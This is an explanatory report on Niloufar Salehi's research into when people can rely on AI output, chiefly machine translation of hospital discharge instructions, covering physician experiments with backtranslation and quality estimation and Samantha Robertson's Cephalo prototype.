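# Niloufar Salehi's research on reliability and appropriate trust in AI outputs

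## What Salehi studies and what reliability means in her work

Niloufar Salehi is an associate professor in the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. She works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how to design them well. Much of her work concerns people who act on the output of AI and other algorithms that they cannot check. For example, a doctor who speaks no Chinese might hand a patient a page of Chinese from Google Translate, or a family might receive a school place through a matching procedure without knowing how it works. Salehi and her co-authors study when it is reasonable to rely on such output and how better design could help people tell.

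Salehi received her doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 2018. She mainly studies machine translation, the algorithms that match students to public schools, and online harassment, where she draws on restorative justice to ask what people who have been harmed need. Her translation work dates back to at least 2021, when Robertson, Deng and colleagues, including Salehi, argued in *Three Directions for the Design of Human-Centered Machine Translation* that users need help understanding when to rely on a translation.

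A grant from the US National Science Foundation's Fairness in AI programme then paid for a larger project from 2022 to 2024. Marine Carpuat, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, led it with Ge Gao, of Maryland's information school, and Salehi. The University of Maryland's *FAI* project page lists an award of $999,757 and describes a planned bot that would join text conversations much as an interpreter does, guiding people towards sentences that translate well and stepping in when it detected a misunderstanding. In the University of Maryland's *Improving Fairness and Trust in AI Used for College Admissions*, Carpuat said this was fairness research because bad translations do the most harm to immigrants and others who live or work in places where they don't know the dominant language.

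In 2024 Salehi co-founded a company, Across AI, with Steven Mih and Afshin Nikzad, an algorithms researcher who had worked with her on school assignment. According to CRN's *Startup Across AI Looks To Improve Agentic AI Tech For Business Workflows*, the founders' premise was that current AI agents are too unreliable for complex business processes. This is a sales pitch rather than a research finding, but it extends the same concern about reliability to business. By August 2025 she had paused her professorship and was co-CEO, according to the podcast notes for In Her Ellement's *Building with Purpose with Across AI’s Nilou Salehi* (2025).

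### One question, two kinds of system

In *Designing Reliable Human-AI Interactions*, a talk at Maryland, Salehi (2024) asked how users can trust an AI system "that fails in unpredictable ways". She gave several reasons why it is hard to tell users when to rely on a model. It can produce an enormous range of outputs. The line between inputs it handles well and those it handles badly is erratic, so a few good results are weak evidence that the next one will be good. An automatic explanation of the output may also be wrong. Salehi (2025) asked the same question, under the same title, at a workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

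Salehi pairs machine translation with school assignment in both talks because they leave people unable to judge the output for different reasons. Users of machine translation usually have a fair idea of what a good result would be (the same meaning in the other language) but cannot see whether the machine produced it. Unlike a language model, a student assignment algorithm computes a match from families' rankings of schools, the district's priority rules and the number of places. Families can see the result, a place at a named school, but people disagree about what would make it a good one. Whether families accept the system depends on whether it respects the community's values. An algorithm can run exactly as its designers intended and still seem broken to parents, as it did in San Francisco.

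### A definition of reliability

Samantha Robertson, whose doctorate Salehi co-supervised, gives the fullest account of what reliability means in this work. In *Designing for Reliability in Algorithmic Systems*, Robertson (2023) starts from an engineering standard that defines reliability as a system's ability to function under stated conditions for a specified period. In her interpretation, a system can be reliable without being perfect, as long as the number and severity of its failures stay acceptable for a given use.

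Under this definition, nobody can judge a system's reliability by examining the system alone. Robertson divides the assessment into three tasks: learning how people will use the system, estimating how well it performs in that use, and deciding whether that performance is acceptable.

A model with the same error rate can be reliable for one use and unreliable for another. Suppose a translation model gets the meaning wrong in 2 of every 100 sentences, and that the errors occur independently. If someone uses it to read foreign news articles of 20 sentences each, about a third of the articles will contain at least one wrong sentence (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), but the reader will still mostly get the gist. If a hospital uses it to translate written discharge instructions of the same length, about a third of patients will go home with at least one wrong instruction. Many of those errors will be trivial,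 but an error that doubles a dose will not be.

In practice, the hospital might not know its error rate. If the developers measured their 2% on news articles, the rate for clinical shorthand could be quite different. Robertson points out that different people tend to have the different kinds of knowledge needed to assess reliability. Users know their own situation well but have only a vague idea of how the model performs, while developers can measure performance carefully and still misunderstand how people use the model. So two careful people can disagree about whether the same system is reliable.

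The definition doesn't specify whose tolerance for risk counts. A hospital may accept an error rate that its patients, who bear the harm, would refuse. Robertson's answer for school assignment is that people should deliberate together about what the system is for before anyone designs the algorithm. That's sensible advice for a school district, but it is harder to see who would deliberate about a free translation app with users in every country.

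### Three ways to design for it

Robertson takes three approaches to design. One is to teach users what a system can and cannot do, so that their expectations better match its performance. People form a mental model of any tool they use for long, and the model need not be complete or even accurate, as long as it lets them predict when the tool will do badly. Robertson is cautious about using explanations of individual outputs to build such a model, because the evidence she reviews suggests that they shape people's general impression of a system more than they help anyone catch a specific error.

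*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people checked the answers of an AI tool that extracts information from documents. Participants got the full source text, a retrieved passage, or an explanation by a language model. The explanations let people check answers quickly, but also made them trust the tool too much and less likely to detect its errors.

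Another approach is to match evaluation to what people actually do with a system. Robertson cites an AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that was as accurate as specialists in offline tests but struggled in poorly resourced clinics, partly because staff had difficulty capturing images of high enough resolution. Translation researchers had similarly tested quality estimation (a model's prediction of how good a translation is, made without a human translation to compare it with) mostly outside any particular use, so Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested it with physicians in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*.

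Robertson's remaining approach is to help users recover from failures. If mistakes are easy to notice and undo, people can tolerate more of them, and a system that fails fairly often may still be reliable for the task. Much of the usual advice on recovery assumes that users have something else to consult when they doubt the output. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a scan can look at the scan, but someone who doubts a translation into a language they don't know has nothing comparable to look at.

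Giving users more control also has drawbacks. In *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost*, Xiao, Hancock and colleagues, including Salehi, Carpuat and Gao (2025), compared three interfaces for non-native English speakers who use machine translation to communicate. All three helped the speakers keep some control over how they expressed themselves, but the two that had them edit the machine's English hindered communication more than the third did.

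### Why trust in translation goes wrong

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is the act of using its output. One often occurs without the other. In *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) quote a family physician who turned to Google Translate "out of sheer desperation" when no interpreter was available. The physician relied on the tool while having very little trust in it. Salehi and her co-authors want to support appropriate reliance, which means using an output when it is good enough for the purpose and declining it when it is not.

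People can trust machine translation too much or too little. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) covers both the harm from over-trust in high-stakes settings and the loss when people avoid tools that would have helped them. General-purpose language models complicate the problem because they can translate as a hidden step in a longer task, and the user may never know that the model translated anything.

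Deng and colleagues, including Robertson and Salehi, describe five challenges in building appropriate trust. The most basic is that users cannot judge the output. Most research on trust in AI has studied people who know the subject and get advice from a machine, or tasks where common sense helps, but translation users often cannot read what they are evaluating. Many resort to backtranslation, translating the output back into the original language and comparing the result with the original text. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zouhar and others in which seeing the backtranslation raised people's trust without helping them find or fix bad translations. It seems that the mere presence of extra information can reassure people, even when its content should worry them.

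The high quality of current systems creates a further challenge. Neural translation models are especially good at fluency, which means producing sentences that read naturally. Fluency is separate from adequacy, which is whether the translation conveys the meaning of the original. A reader who cannot compare the two texts can judge only fluency, and will naturally tend to take a fluent sentence for a correct one. Deng and colleagues cite a pilot study by Marianna Martindale and Carpuat which suggested that fluent but inadequate translations do not damage trust. If that holds generally, trust grows with each fluent sentence, and fluent mistranslations do not reduce it. High average quality also gives developers less reason to warn users. And users who have learned to trust a system in Spanish may also trust it in a language for which it had far less training data.

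The errors that remain can be severe. In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues published a test of Google Translate on emergency department discharge instructions. Most of the translations were acceptable, but 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones contained errors that could do a patient significant harm. One instruction told the patient to "hold" a kidney medicine until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. In clinical English, "hold" means to stop taking a drug temporarily, but the Chinese translation told the patient to keep taking it.

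Those percentages describe a 2019 product and do not indicate how a current translation system would perform in a hospital. Salehi told SiliconANGLE (2024) that the Chinese results, with roughly 20% of sentences wrong and 8% potentially harmful, started her thinking about reliability. Khoong later became one of her co-authors. The kidney instruction is still relevant because it shows that a mistranslation can reverse the advice and still read like an ordinary sentence, which a lower error rate does not make any easier to spot.

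Translation quality is also hard to score because it depends on context. Many sentences have several acceptable translations, and some have none that fully works. The same mistake may be funny between friends but rude to a stranger. Deng and colleagues treat the variety of uses as a separate challenge. Google Translate offers much the same service to a tourist asking for directions and a nurse taking a medical history, and to people who need one word and people who don't know the language at all. Its performance also varies widely across language pairs and dialects. The researchers recommend studying one setting at a time and building for it, and they began with clinicians.

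This research is hard to do well because the people who would gain most from trustworthy translation are often the hardest to study. Deng and colleagues recall a project on migrants in India in which women were reluctant to be interviewed without their husbands, so the sample skewed towards men. One member of their team planned to observe volunteers using machine translation at COVID testing sites, but changed the plan after realising how much it would burden people who were already overworked. Their evidence from clinicians is also limited, because it comes from 20 interviews in the United States. These can show how some clinicians reason about the tools, but not how often clinicians use them.

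### Reliability as a property of an agent

Other researchers use "reliability" for something they can measure in the system itself. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan summarise their 2026 study of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making purchases or dealing with a customer. They divide reliability into four dimensions, borrowing from aviation, nuclear and automotive engineering, where average performance has never been enough. Consistency means getting the same task right every time, and robustness means coping with imperfect conditions. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success, and safety is how bad its failures are.

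They turned these dimensions into 12 metrics and tested agents built on 14 models, released over 18 months, on a general assistant benchmark and a customer service simulation. They ran every task five times with reworded instructions and injected faults into the agents' tools. Accuracy rose substantially over the 18 months, while reliability improved only modestly. Outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. Most agents handled server crashes well but did much worse when instructions were reworded. Predictability was the weakest dimension. On one benchmark, most models distinguished their correct answers from their wrong ones no better than chance. Stronger models have come out since the paper appeared in February 2026, so the scores may not hold for current models.

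Rabanser and colleagues treat how often an agent fails as a matter of accuracy and how it fails as a matter of reliability, whereas Robertson counts the number of failures as part of reliability. An agent that fails 40% of its tasks, always the same ones, and flags each of them in advance would do very well on consistency and predictability. By Robertson's definition, it could be far too unreliable for a company that wants to leave it running overnight, but entirely reliable for one with staff to take over the flagged tasks.

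The two approaches mostly fit together, though. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the full paper, presents its notion of reliability as a "working operationalization for measurement", not a formal redefinition, and Rabanser and colleagues tell companies to run their own evaluations in their own context. For the second of Robertson's tasks, estimating performance, their metrics give much more information than a single error rate. Sensitivity to wording, for instance, matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to get a better translation by rephrasing. But the metrics cannot determine how much failure a particular group of people should accept. That decision is central to Robertson's definition, which includes no instruments or thresholds for making it.

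Salehi's work differs from that of Rabanser and colleagues on human review. They allow a reliability "discount" to tools that assist a person instead of acting alone, on the grounds that someone reviews the output. In the hospital cases Salehi studies, the reviewer often cannot read the output. A doctor who doesn't read Chinese can look over the translated page before she hands it to the patient, but she will still miss the mistranslated kidney instruction.

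## Physicians deciding whether to give a patient a machine translation

Before testing any remedy, Salehi's group interviewed 20 clinicians in the United States about how they coped with patients whose language they did not speak (Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi, 2022, *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings*). The clinicians were physicians, surgeons, nurses and midwives, and 15 of them worked in family medicine or obstetrics and gynaecology.

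Nineteen of the 20 physicians had used Google Translate to check particular words in a language they partly knew. An obstetrician who speaks Spanish used it to confirm terms. A few described using it because they could not find an interpreter. On a Sunday, one physician typed explanations for a Russian-speaking patient, who typed back his answers. These uses carry very different risks, because the obstetrician can reject a Spanish word that looks wrong, while the other physician had no way to check the Russian.

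Clinicians were fairly relaxed about using the tool to take a patient's history or ask simple bedside questions, such as whether the patient felt sick. They thought an interpreter was essential for consent to surgery, although the researchers write that no law required one. They were concerned about accuracy, but they also expected to answer for any mistranslation themselves, whereas an interpreter who verified the patient's consent gave them some protection. "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate," a nephrologist said. So they judged the stakes partly by their own legal exposure, which does not always match the danger to the patient, since an allergy missed while taking a history could kill someone.

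Current federal rules require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation of written text when accuracy is essential or the original is complex or technical, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Discharge instructions that list drugs and doses seem to qualify. A physician in a hospital that falls under the rule should therefore not decide alone whether to give a patient such a translation, though a translator may not be available on a Sunday.

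The clinicians had four ways of checking that they had got through to a patient:

- They put things in plain English, without medical jargon, before the interpreter or the machine translated them.
- They asked interpreters to repeat back in English what they had just told the patient, which is backtranslation by a person.
- They drew and mimed. A physician who could find no Marshallese interpreter had the patient mime the plan back to her.
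- They watched for the reaction they expected, and asked patients to explain the plan in their own words. A simple "yes" meant little, because many patients said it out of deference.

Most of these checks need the patient in the room. For written take-home instructions, the physician can simplify the English beforehand but needs some other way to judge the translation.

### An experiment with 65 physicians

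In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, including Salehi, tested two ways of judging a machine translation. They recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from six real discharge instructions, each with a Chinese version from Google Translate. The researchers chose many sentences that Google Translate was likely to get wrong, such as ones containing words with several meanings.

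For each of the 28 sentences, physicians decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They first judged all the sentences without help, then judged them again with one of two randomly assigned aids. Thirty-five physicians saw a backtranslation, also from Google Translate, and the other 30 saw a verdict from a quality estimation model. The researchers told all the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, and to ignore lawsuits and regulations. This kept the focus on whether the patient would understand, but it also removed the worry about blame that had mattered so much in the interviews.

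Three bilingual physicians separately judged whether each translation was adequate and rated its clinical risk on a five-level scale from insignificant to life-threatening. They then met with the lead author to settle disagreements about risk. They judged 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated nine as at least a moderate risk. Based on their adequacy judgments, the correct decision was to give the patient an adequate translation and withhold an inadequate one.

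The quality estimation model, COMET-QE, gives each translation a score between −1 and 1, which would mean little to a doctor. To turn scores into words, the researchers had a bilingual physician judge 125 sentences from simulated medical conversations and used those judgments to choose cut-offs. For a score above 0.101, physicians read that the meaning was consistent with the source. Between 0.072 and 0.101, they read that the translation kept most of the meaning, and below 0.072, that it kept only some and missed significant parts. The middle band covers less than 2% of the scale, yet 10 of the 28 sentences fell into it, so a small difference in score could change the label.

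The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. The score for each decision is the physician's confidence divided by 5, positive if the decision was right and negative if it was wrong, and the physician's result is the average over all sentences. For example, someone who is right at confidence 5 and 3, and wrong at 4 and 1, gets (1 + 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.15. The measure penalises confident mistakes, but it is an imperfect test of whether people's confidence is well judged, because a physician who expects to be right 60% of the time can maximise their expected score by claiming full confidence every time.

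### Better on average, worse on the dangerous errors

Physicians with quality estimation did better on this measure. They averaged 19.6 (the paper's means are apparently multiplied by 100), up from 11.2 in their baseline round. Physicians with backtranslation averaged 8.6, not significantly different from their baseline of 7.9. The groups were 11 points apart at the end, but they were already about 3 points apart before anyone got help.

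None of these scores is high. A physician who gave patients every translation with full confidence would have scored about 7, roughly the same as the backtranslation group. One who gave patients only the translations labelled "consistent", also with full confidence, would have scored about 36. The labels helped, but physicians would have scored higher by always following them.

For the translations that could do the most harm, the result was the other way round. The paper gives the share of physicians who made the right decision on a sample of sentences, including these six:

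| What the English sentence said | Risk of the translation | Right with backtranslation | Right with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| You fainted because of a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
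| Don't drink or drive while taking this painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

The labels explain much of the gap. COMET-QE rated two of the nine risky translations "consistent" and another five, including both high-risk ones, as keeping most of the meaning. Physicians could not tell from that second label whether the antibiotic instruction was missing a polite phrase or a dose, and nearly half gave it to the patient. The life-threatening translation got the lowest label, and 80% of physicians withheld it.

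Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids but did not test a combination. In *Evaluating Machine Translation Systems in Emergency Rooms*, an article from the AI research institute TRAILS, Carpuat still warned that strategies people devise for themselves, such as backtranslation, can be misleading.

### How a backtranslation can mislead

A backtranslation can mislead because translating back into the original language can introduce a new error or hide one in the translation. *Quality Estimation via Backtranslation at the WMT 2022 Quality Estimation Task* (Agrawal, Salehi and colleagues, 2022) gives an English-Czech example in which the system left the word "promulgate" in English. The word came back intact, so an English speaker comparing the two English texts would see nothing wrong with it.

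Agrawal and colleagues tested whether software could estimate translation quality by comparing a text with its backtranslation. For English-Czech, their best backtranslation score had a correlation of 0.29 with human ratings, against 0.52 for a COMET quality estimation model. Among the very worst translations, both correlations were weak, but the backtranslation score did better, at 0.23 against 0.14. Software computes this score, so its advantage can't come from backtranslations making a reader more suspicious. This is some evidence that backtranslations contain information about bad translations that quality estimation misses.

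How much a backtranslation reveals also depends on the system that produces it. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, such as changing "must" to "should", and had a small language model translate the text back into English. Excluding errors that removed a condition, 87% were visible in the backtranslation. After training on the manufacturer's other manuals, the model scored higher on translation quality, but only 67% of the errors were visible. It tended to restore the wording it had seen in training. A hospital that trained a translation model on its own discharge instructions might have the same problem.

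### More discerning or just more suspicious?

Backtranslated English often reads awkwardly, which may have made physicians wary of every translation. That could explain the high catch rates with backtranslation even if it didn't help physicians tell dangerous translations from safe ones, because a physician who withheld all 28 would have caught every dangerous error.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), a paper on how people use AI recommendations, draws on signal detection theory to separate people's general inclination to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. The usual measure of that ability is d′, which here would compare how often people withhold bad translations with how often they withhold good ones, after converting both rates to positions on a normal curve. Suppose a wary group withholds 90% of bad translations and 60% of good ones, while a relaxed group withholds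 50% and 15%. The wary group catches far more errors, but d′ is about 1.03 for both groups, so neither is better at telling good translations from bad.

Some of the evidence suggests that the physicians became warier. Those with backtranslation did worse than the quality estimation group on adequate translations. Their overall score hardly moved from baseline, so losses on good translations must have offset any gains on bad ones. Afterwards they rated their confidence in using Google Translate at work at 1.6 out of 5. But in the table above they withheld the more dangerous translations more often, which they would not have done if they had been equally suspicious of every translation. They probably became both warier and somewhat more discerning.

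Wariness also has a greater downside in ordinary use than in the experiment, where almost half the translations were inadequate. If one in five translations is bad, roughly the rate Khoong and colleagues found for Chinese in 2019, the wary group in the example would withhold 48 good translations for every 18 bad ones. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for drug doses, but probably not for a clinic's opening hours.

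### The follow-up with lay users

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) provide clearer evidence on this question, though from lay users. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed data from 72. Participants imagined sharing COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour and judged whether each of 20 translations was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person. The researchers had planted errors in many of the translations. Five bilingual annotators judged, by majority vote, that ten of the 20 were safe and ten needed review.

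Participants judged each sentence first without feedback, then with one of four kinds of feedback (18 people per kind). One group saw highlights on the Spanish words that a quality estimation model had marked as errors. Another read a language model's short assessment, and a third saw a backtranslation. The fourth saw a table of questions about the English text, with answers from the original beside answers from the backtranslation so that differences stood out.

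| Feedback | Accuracy before and after | Confidence-weighted accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% → 64.7% | 0.16 → 0.24 |
| Language model explanation | 63.4% → 69.3% | 0.23 → 0.35 |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% → 71.6% | 0.19 → 0.39 |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% → 76.5% | 0.28 → 0.49 |

Accuracy improved significantly with every aid except the highlights. Each group made 180 decisions about good translations and 180 about bad ones. With backtranslation, people accepted 146 of the good translations, up from 125, and rejected 112 of the bad ones, up from 91. They improved equally on both, so they had become better at telling good translations from bad ones (d′ rose from about 0.5 to 1.2). The language model's explanations had more of the effect that one might fear from backtranslation, with people rejecting more translations, good and bad alike. They rejected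 123 of the bad translations, up from 95, but accepted 124 of the good ones, down from 131.

In both the follow-up and the physician experiment, backtranslation helped people catch bad translations, but the results differed on whether it improved overall judgement. The follow-up's lay users also caught far fewer errors than the physicians. Even with backtranslation, they passed 38% of the bad translations as safe. Physicians may have done better because they knew which details mattered, or because the Chinese errors were more glaring than the planted Spanish ones, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

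The poor result for highlights is not strong evidence against the quality labels that physicians saw. Participants could not read the highlighted Spanish words. To compare the four kinds of feedback fairly, Ki and colleagues also chose sentences so that each kind was wrong about equally often, and the highlights pointed to the right decision for only 9 of the 20 sentences. The physicians' labels did so for 19 of 28, if any label below "consistent" counts as advice to withhold the translation.

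The follow-up also helps address a weakness in the physician experiment, where the baseline round always came first and physicians might have improved just by seeing the sentences again. Ki and colleagues had another 18 people judge every sentence twice with no feedback, and their accuracy went from 61.3% to 60.5%. The physicians with backtranslation also saw everything twice and barely improved overall. Repetition therefore probably doesn't explain the gain with quality estimation, although a group of physicians with no aid in either round would have been a better test.

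### Clinical risk and the patient

A more serious problem is that Mehandru and colleagues scored decisions by adequacy rather than clinical risk. Robertson's definition of reliability depends on how severe failures are in a particular use, but here a physician received the same penalty for passing a harmless error as for passing the life-threatening epilepsy instruction. At least four of the 13 inadequate translations posed no more than a mild risk. Giving a patient one of these counted as a mistake, even if the patient would have been better off with it than with nothing in Chinese. For a hospital that mainly wants to stop dangerous instructions, the catch rates matter more than the average score, and they favour backtranslation.

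Physicians also could not correct a sentence. The English antibiotic instruction began "Please START taking and Doxycycline", plainly a typing slip. In practice, a doctor who saw a garbled backtranslation could fix the English and try again.

Neither experiment included the people who would receive the translations. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put 452 museum visitors in a position similar to a patient's by having them read English translations of Spanish messages. Visitors who knew no Spanish did not notice any of the types of error, including clumsy English that native speakers had spotted when the researchers tested the material. The task was low-stakes, and patients may read more carefully, but relying on them to catch errors a physician has missed would be unwise.

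Patients may not understand even an accurate translation. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* describes a randomised study in London in which healthy Bengali or Sylheti speakers with limited English read a translated booklet about cancer treatment. The machine translation had 11 errors that changed the meaning, and the professional translation had one. Only 19 of the 121 readers understood what the treatment was meant to achieve, and those with the professional translation did no better. Because so few people understood either version, the study was unlikely to detect any harm from the machine translation's extra errors.

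## A translation tool built on verified phrases

Backtranslation and quality estimation help people judge a translation after a machine has written it. In her dissertation, Robertson also tries to prevent bad translations by steering clinicians towards sentences that already have a trusted translation. Her prototype, Cephalo, translates discharge instructions from emergency departments. Salehi, Khoong and four others contributed to the research. Robertson's CV lists a paper on Cephalo, co-authored with Salehi, as under review in 2023 at UIST, a human-computer interaction conference. The paper seems not to have been published, so the dissertation is the main account of the work.

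A hospital with no translator available can use machine translation or a phrasebook of professional translations. Machine translation accepts any sentence but may translate it incorrectly. Phrasebooks are dependable, but a doctor who doesn't speak the language can't adapt the phrases to a particular patient. In earlier studies, clinicians and patients preferred phrasebooks because communication was clearer, even though the fixed phrases limited what they could say.

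Cephalo is a compromise between the two. It relies on a retrieval index, which stores pairs of sentences in English and the patient's language. When a clinician types a sentence, Cephalo shows the stored pairs it is using, and she compares her English with the stored English. Unlike a backtranslation, the stored English is the text that the translator worked from. The clinician can then judge whether her sentence is close to one with a trusted translation, but not whether the new translation is right.

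### Building the index

Robertson collected 3,089 discharge instructions from a San Francisco emergency department and used software to group similar sentences. She and her collaborators used the 63 largest groups to write 163 templates, such as "We think your [SYMPTOM] is due to [CONDITION]." GPT-4 filled the blanks with invented details, which kept patients' own records out of the index. Robertson added sentences from public discharge templates, synthetic discharge summaries and European Medicines Agency drug documents. The dissertation gives a total of 8,706 sentence pairs, although the four parts add up to 9,347.

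The prototype translates into German because the drug documents, by far the largest part, already existed in both languages. For everything else, Robertson saved money by using Google Translate instead of professional translators. So most of the phrases a doctor would want for discharge instructions had not been verified by a person. Robertson strongly advises against this shortcut in any system for clinical use.

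### The template method

Suppose a doctor types "Your joint pain probably comes from rheumatoid arthritis." Cephalo's template method has three steps:

1. It compares the sentence with every template, using numerical representations of their meaning, and suggests the closest one, ideally "We think your [SYMPTOM] is due to [CONDITION]."
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo picks out "joint pain" and "rheumatoid arthritis" to fill the blanks.
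3. GPT-3.5 Turbo puts the German terms into the German template and corrects the grammar.

The first two steps happen in English, so the doctor can check them and choose a different template or different terms. She can't check the third step. Cephalo colours the words the model added to the German template, so she can see how much the model changed but not whether the changes are correct.

To test the templates' coverage, Robertson matched them by hand to 203 sentences from 25 real discharge instructions that she had set aside. Physicians rated the matches. For 60% of the sentences, a template conveyed all or most of the meaning. For 20%, no template conveyed any of it. The physicians judged that 31% of the best available matches could cause clinically significant, but not life-threatening, harm if the patient received only the template. Many of the gaps would be easy to fill because they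 concerned general advice such as hand washing.

The software did worse than a person at finding templates. When a good template existed, it ranked the best one first only 34% of the time. Cephalo therefore suggests a template only if its similarity score is above a cut-off. At the cut-off Robertson chose, it made suggestions for 39% of the sentences, and 44% of those suggestions were good. At a stricter cut-off, 7 of its 10 suggestions were good, but those 10 covered only 5% of the sentences.

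In a separate test, GPT-3.5 Turbo also found only 46% of the terms it was supposed to extract. It sometimes rewrote the German substantially while filling in a template. A current language model would probably do both better. The rewriting is more worrying than the missed terms, because the doctor can add a missing term herself but cannot read the German to check it.

### The flexible method

For sentences with no suitable template, Cephalo uses nearest neighbour machine translation, a method developed by Khandelwal and colleagues. An ordinary translation model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a probability. Before each token, Cephalo also searches the index for the ten points in stored translations where the English sentence and the German so far most resemble the current ones, and retrieves the token that came next at each point. It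 weights each of these neighbours in proportion to exp(−*d*/*T*), where *d* is the neighbour's distance from the current context and *T* is a setting that Robertson fixed at 1,000. It then adds up the weights for each token and scales the totals to sum to 1, which gives a second set of probabilities.

Cephalo then mixes the two predictions:

p = λ · p(neighbours) + (1 − λ) · p(base model)

Robertson set λ to 0.5, which gives the base model and the neighbours equal weight. Suppose the base model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.3, while the neighbours give A 0.1 and B 0.8. Then A gets 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35, and B gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Cephalo outputs B, although the base model alone would have output A. Because the method leaves the base model unchanged, a hospital could add new translations to the index without retraining anything.

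Robertson defines two measures of how much a translation relies on the index. Utilization is the share of its tokens that match the neighbours' most probable token. This includes tokens that the base model would have written anyway, so high utilization doesn't prove that the index changed the translation. Relevance is based on the distance to the nearest neighbour that supports each matching token. Cephalo averages these distances and reverses the sign, so a higher score means closer neighbours.

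People who tried early versions found the raw scores hard to interpret, so Cephalo turns them into advice:

- If utilization is low, it warns that the translation is hardly using the database and suggests rephrasing.
- If utilization is high but relevance is low, it warns that the translation is using sentences unlike the user's and that the risk of error is high. It again suggests rephrasing.
- If both are at least moderate, it tells the user that the translation is likely to be consistent with those in the database.

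"Low" means in the bottom 40% of scores on Robertson's test sentences. The cut-offs are therefore relative to the other sentences and not tied to any error rate or level of clinical risk. A hospital would still have to find out how often translations without warnings were dangerously wrong.

### Higher scores, but against which references?

Robertson tested the flexible method with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a translation's words and short phrases overlap with those of a reference translation.

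| Test sentences | Source of the references | Base model | Flexible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from Cephalo's templates | Google Translate | 39.87 | 60.30 |
| Public discharge instructions | Google Translate | 40.29 | 65.76 |
| Synthetic discharge summaries | Google Translate | 41.71 | 42.34 |
| Drug documents | Existing German versions | 45.71 | 44.91 |

The reference translations for the discharge instructions came from Google Translate, which had also translated the similar sentences in the index. The large gains of 20 to 25 points on these instructions therefore show closer agreement with Google Translate, and no person judged whether the German was better. The flexible method made no significant difference on the drug documents, the only set whose references did not come from Google Translate.

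Robertson's explanation is that retrieval helps most when text is repetitive, as discharge instructions are. This is plausible because the discharge summaries barely gained, even though they also had Google Translate references. Khandelwal and colleagues had earlier gained 14.5 points on medical text by using retrieval with an index about 20 times as large. Retrieval can therefore improve medical translation, but Robertson's test can't show how much it would improve discharge instructions if the index contained professional translations.

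Relevance helped predict which translations would score well. The 20% of sentences with the highest relevance scored 73.04, compared with 48.34 for the whole test set. The base model also did better on these sentences, scoring 52.63 compared with 43.97 overall, so some of them were easier to translate.

### Eighteen people try Cephalo

Robertson then watched 18 people use Cephalo. All had grown up speaking English and could not read German. They were aged 18 to 27, 17 were students at Berkeley, and none were clinicians. Each edited a short set of fictional discharge instructions, written by physicians, to make the text translate better.

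Participants worked on the same text twice. In the control condition, they saw only the English sentences and the base model's translations, much as in an ordinary translation app. They then restarted from the original text with the full version of Cephalo. The control always came first because people in pilot sessions had learned so much from Cephalo that using it first would have influenced how they edited without it. The statistics cover 14 people and exclude the first four sessions, which were pilots.

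Without Cephalo, participants relied on their own theories of what is hard for machines to translate. Twelve said they wanted sentences to be "simple", but they found such rules hard to apply. One participant pointed out that "feeling back to your normal self" was idiomatic, yet only one of the four others who saw the phrase changed it. Fourteen of the 18 also looked for clues in the German, such as familiar-looking words. This sometimes misled them. The German *sie*, for example, looks like "see" but can mean "she".

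With Cephalo, people paid less attention to the German and more to the stored English. Their edits moved the instructions significantly closer to the index, which had not happened in the control condition. Seventeen of the 18 preferred templates to the flexible method, and participants used a template for 37 of the 65 sentences they submitted. Only six engaged with the advice based on utilization and relevance, and those who tried to follow it struggled to see how an edit would affect the scores.

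The flexible method beat the base model by 22.17 BLEU points on sentences people wrote with Cephalo and by 4.54 points on those they wrote without it. Robertson concludes that Cephalo helps people tailor their edits to the strengths of the flexible method. That is a fair reading, but more than a third of the increase in the gap between the methods came from the base model doing worse on the Cephalo edits. The rest came from the flexible method's score rising from 48.54 to 59.60, which was not a significant difference in such a small sample.

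The references were again Google Translate's translations of whatever English the participant ended up with, so the score would not show if someone had dropped a warning to make a sentence fit a template. Robertson writes that participants edited the instructions without changing the meaning, but she reports no ratings by physicians to support this. Some participants settled for templates they thought were good enough but not ideal. "I'll just leave it like this because I don't think there's a better alternative," one said.

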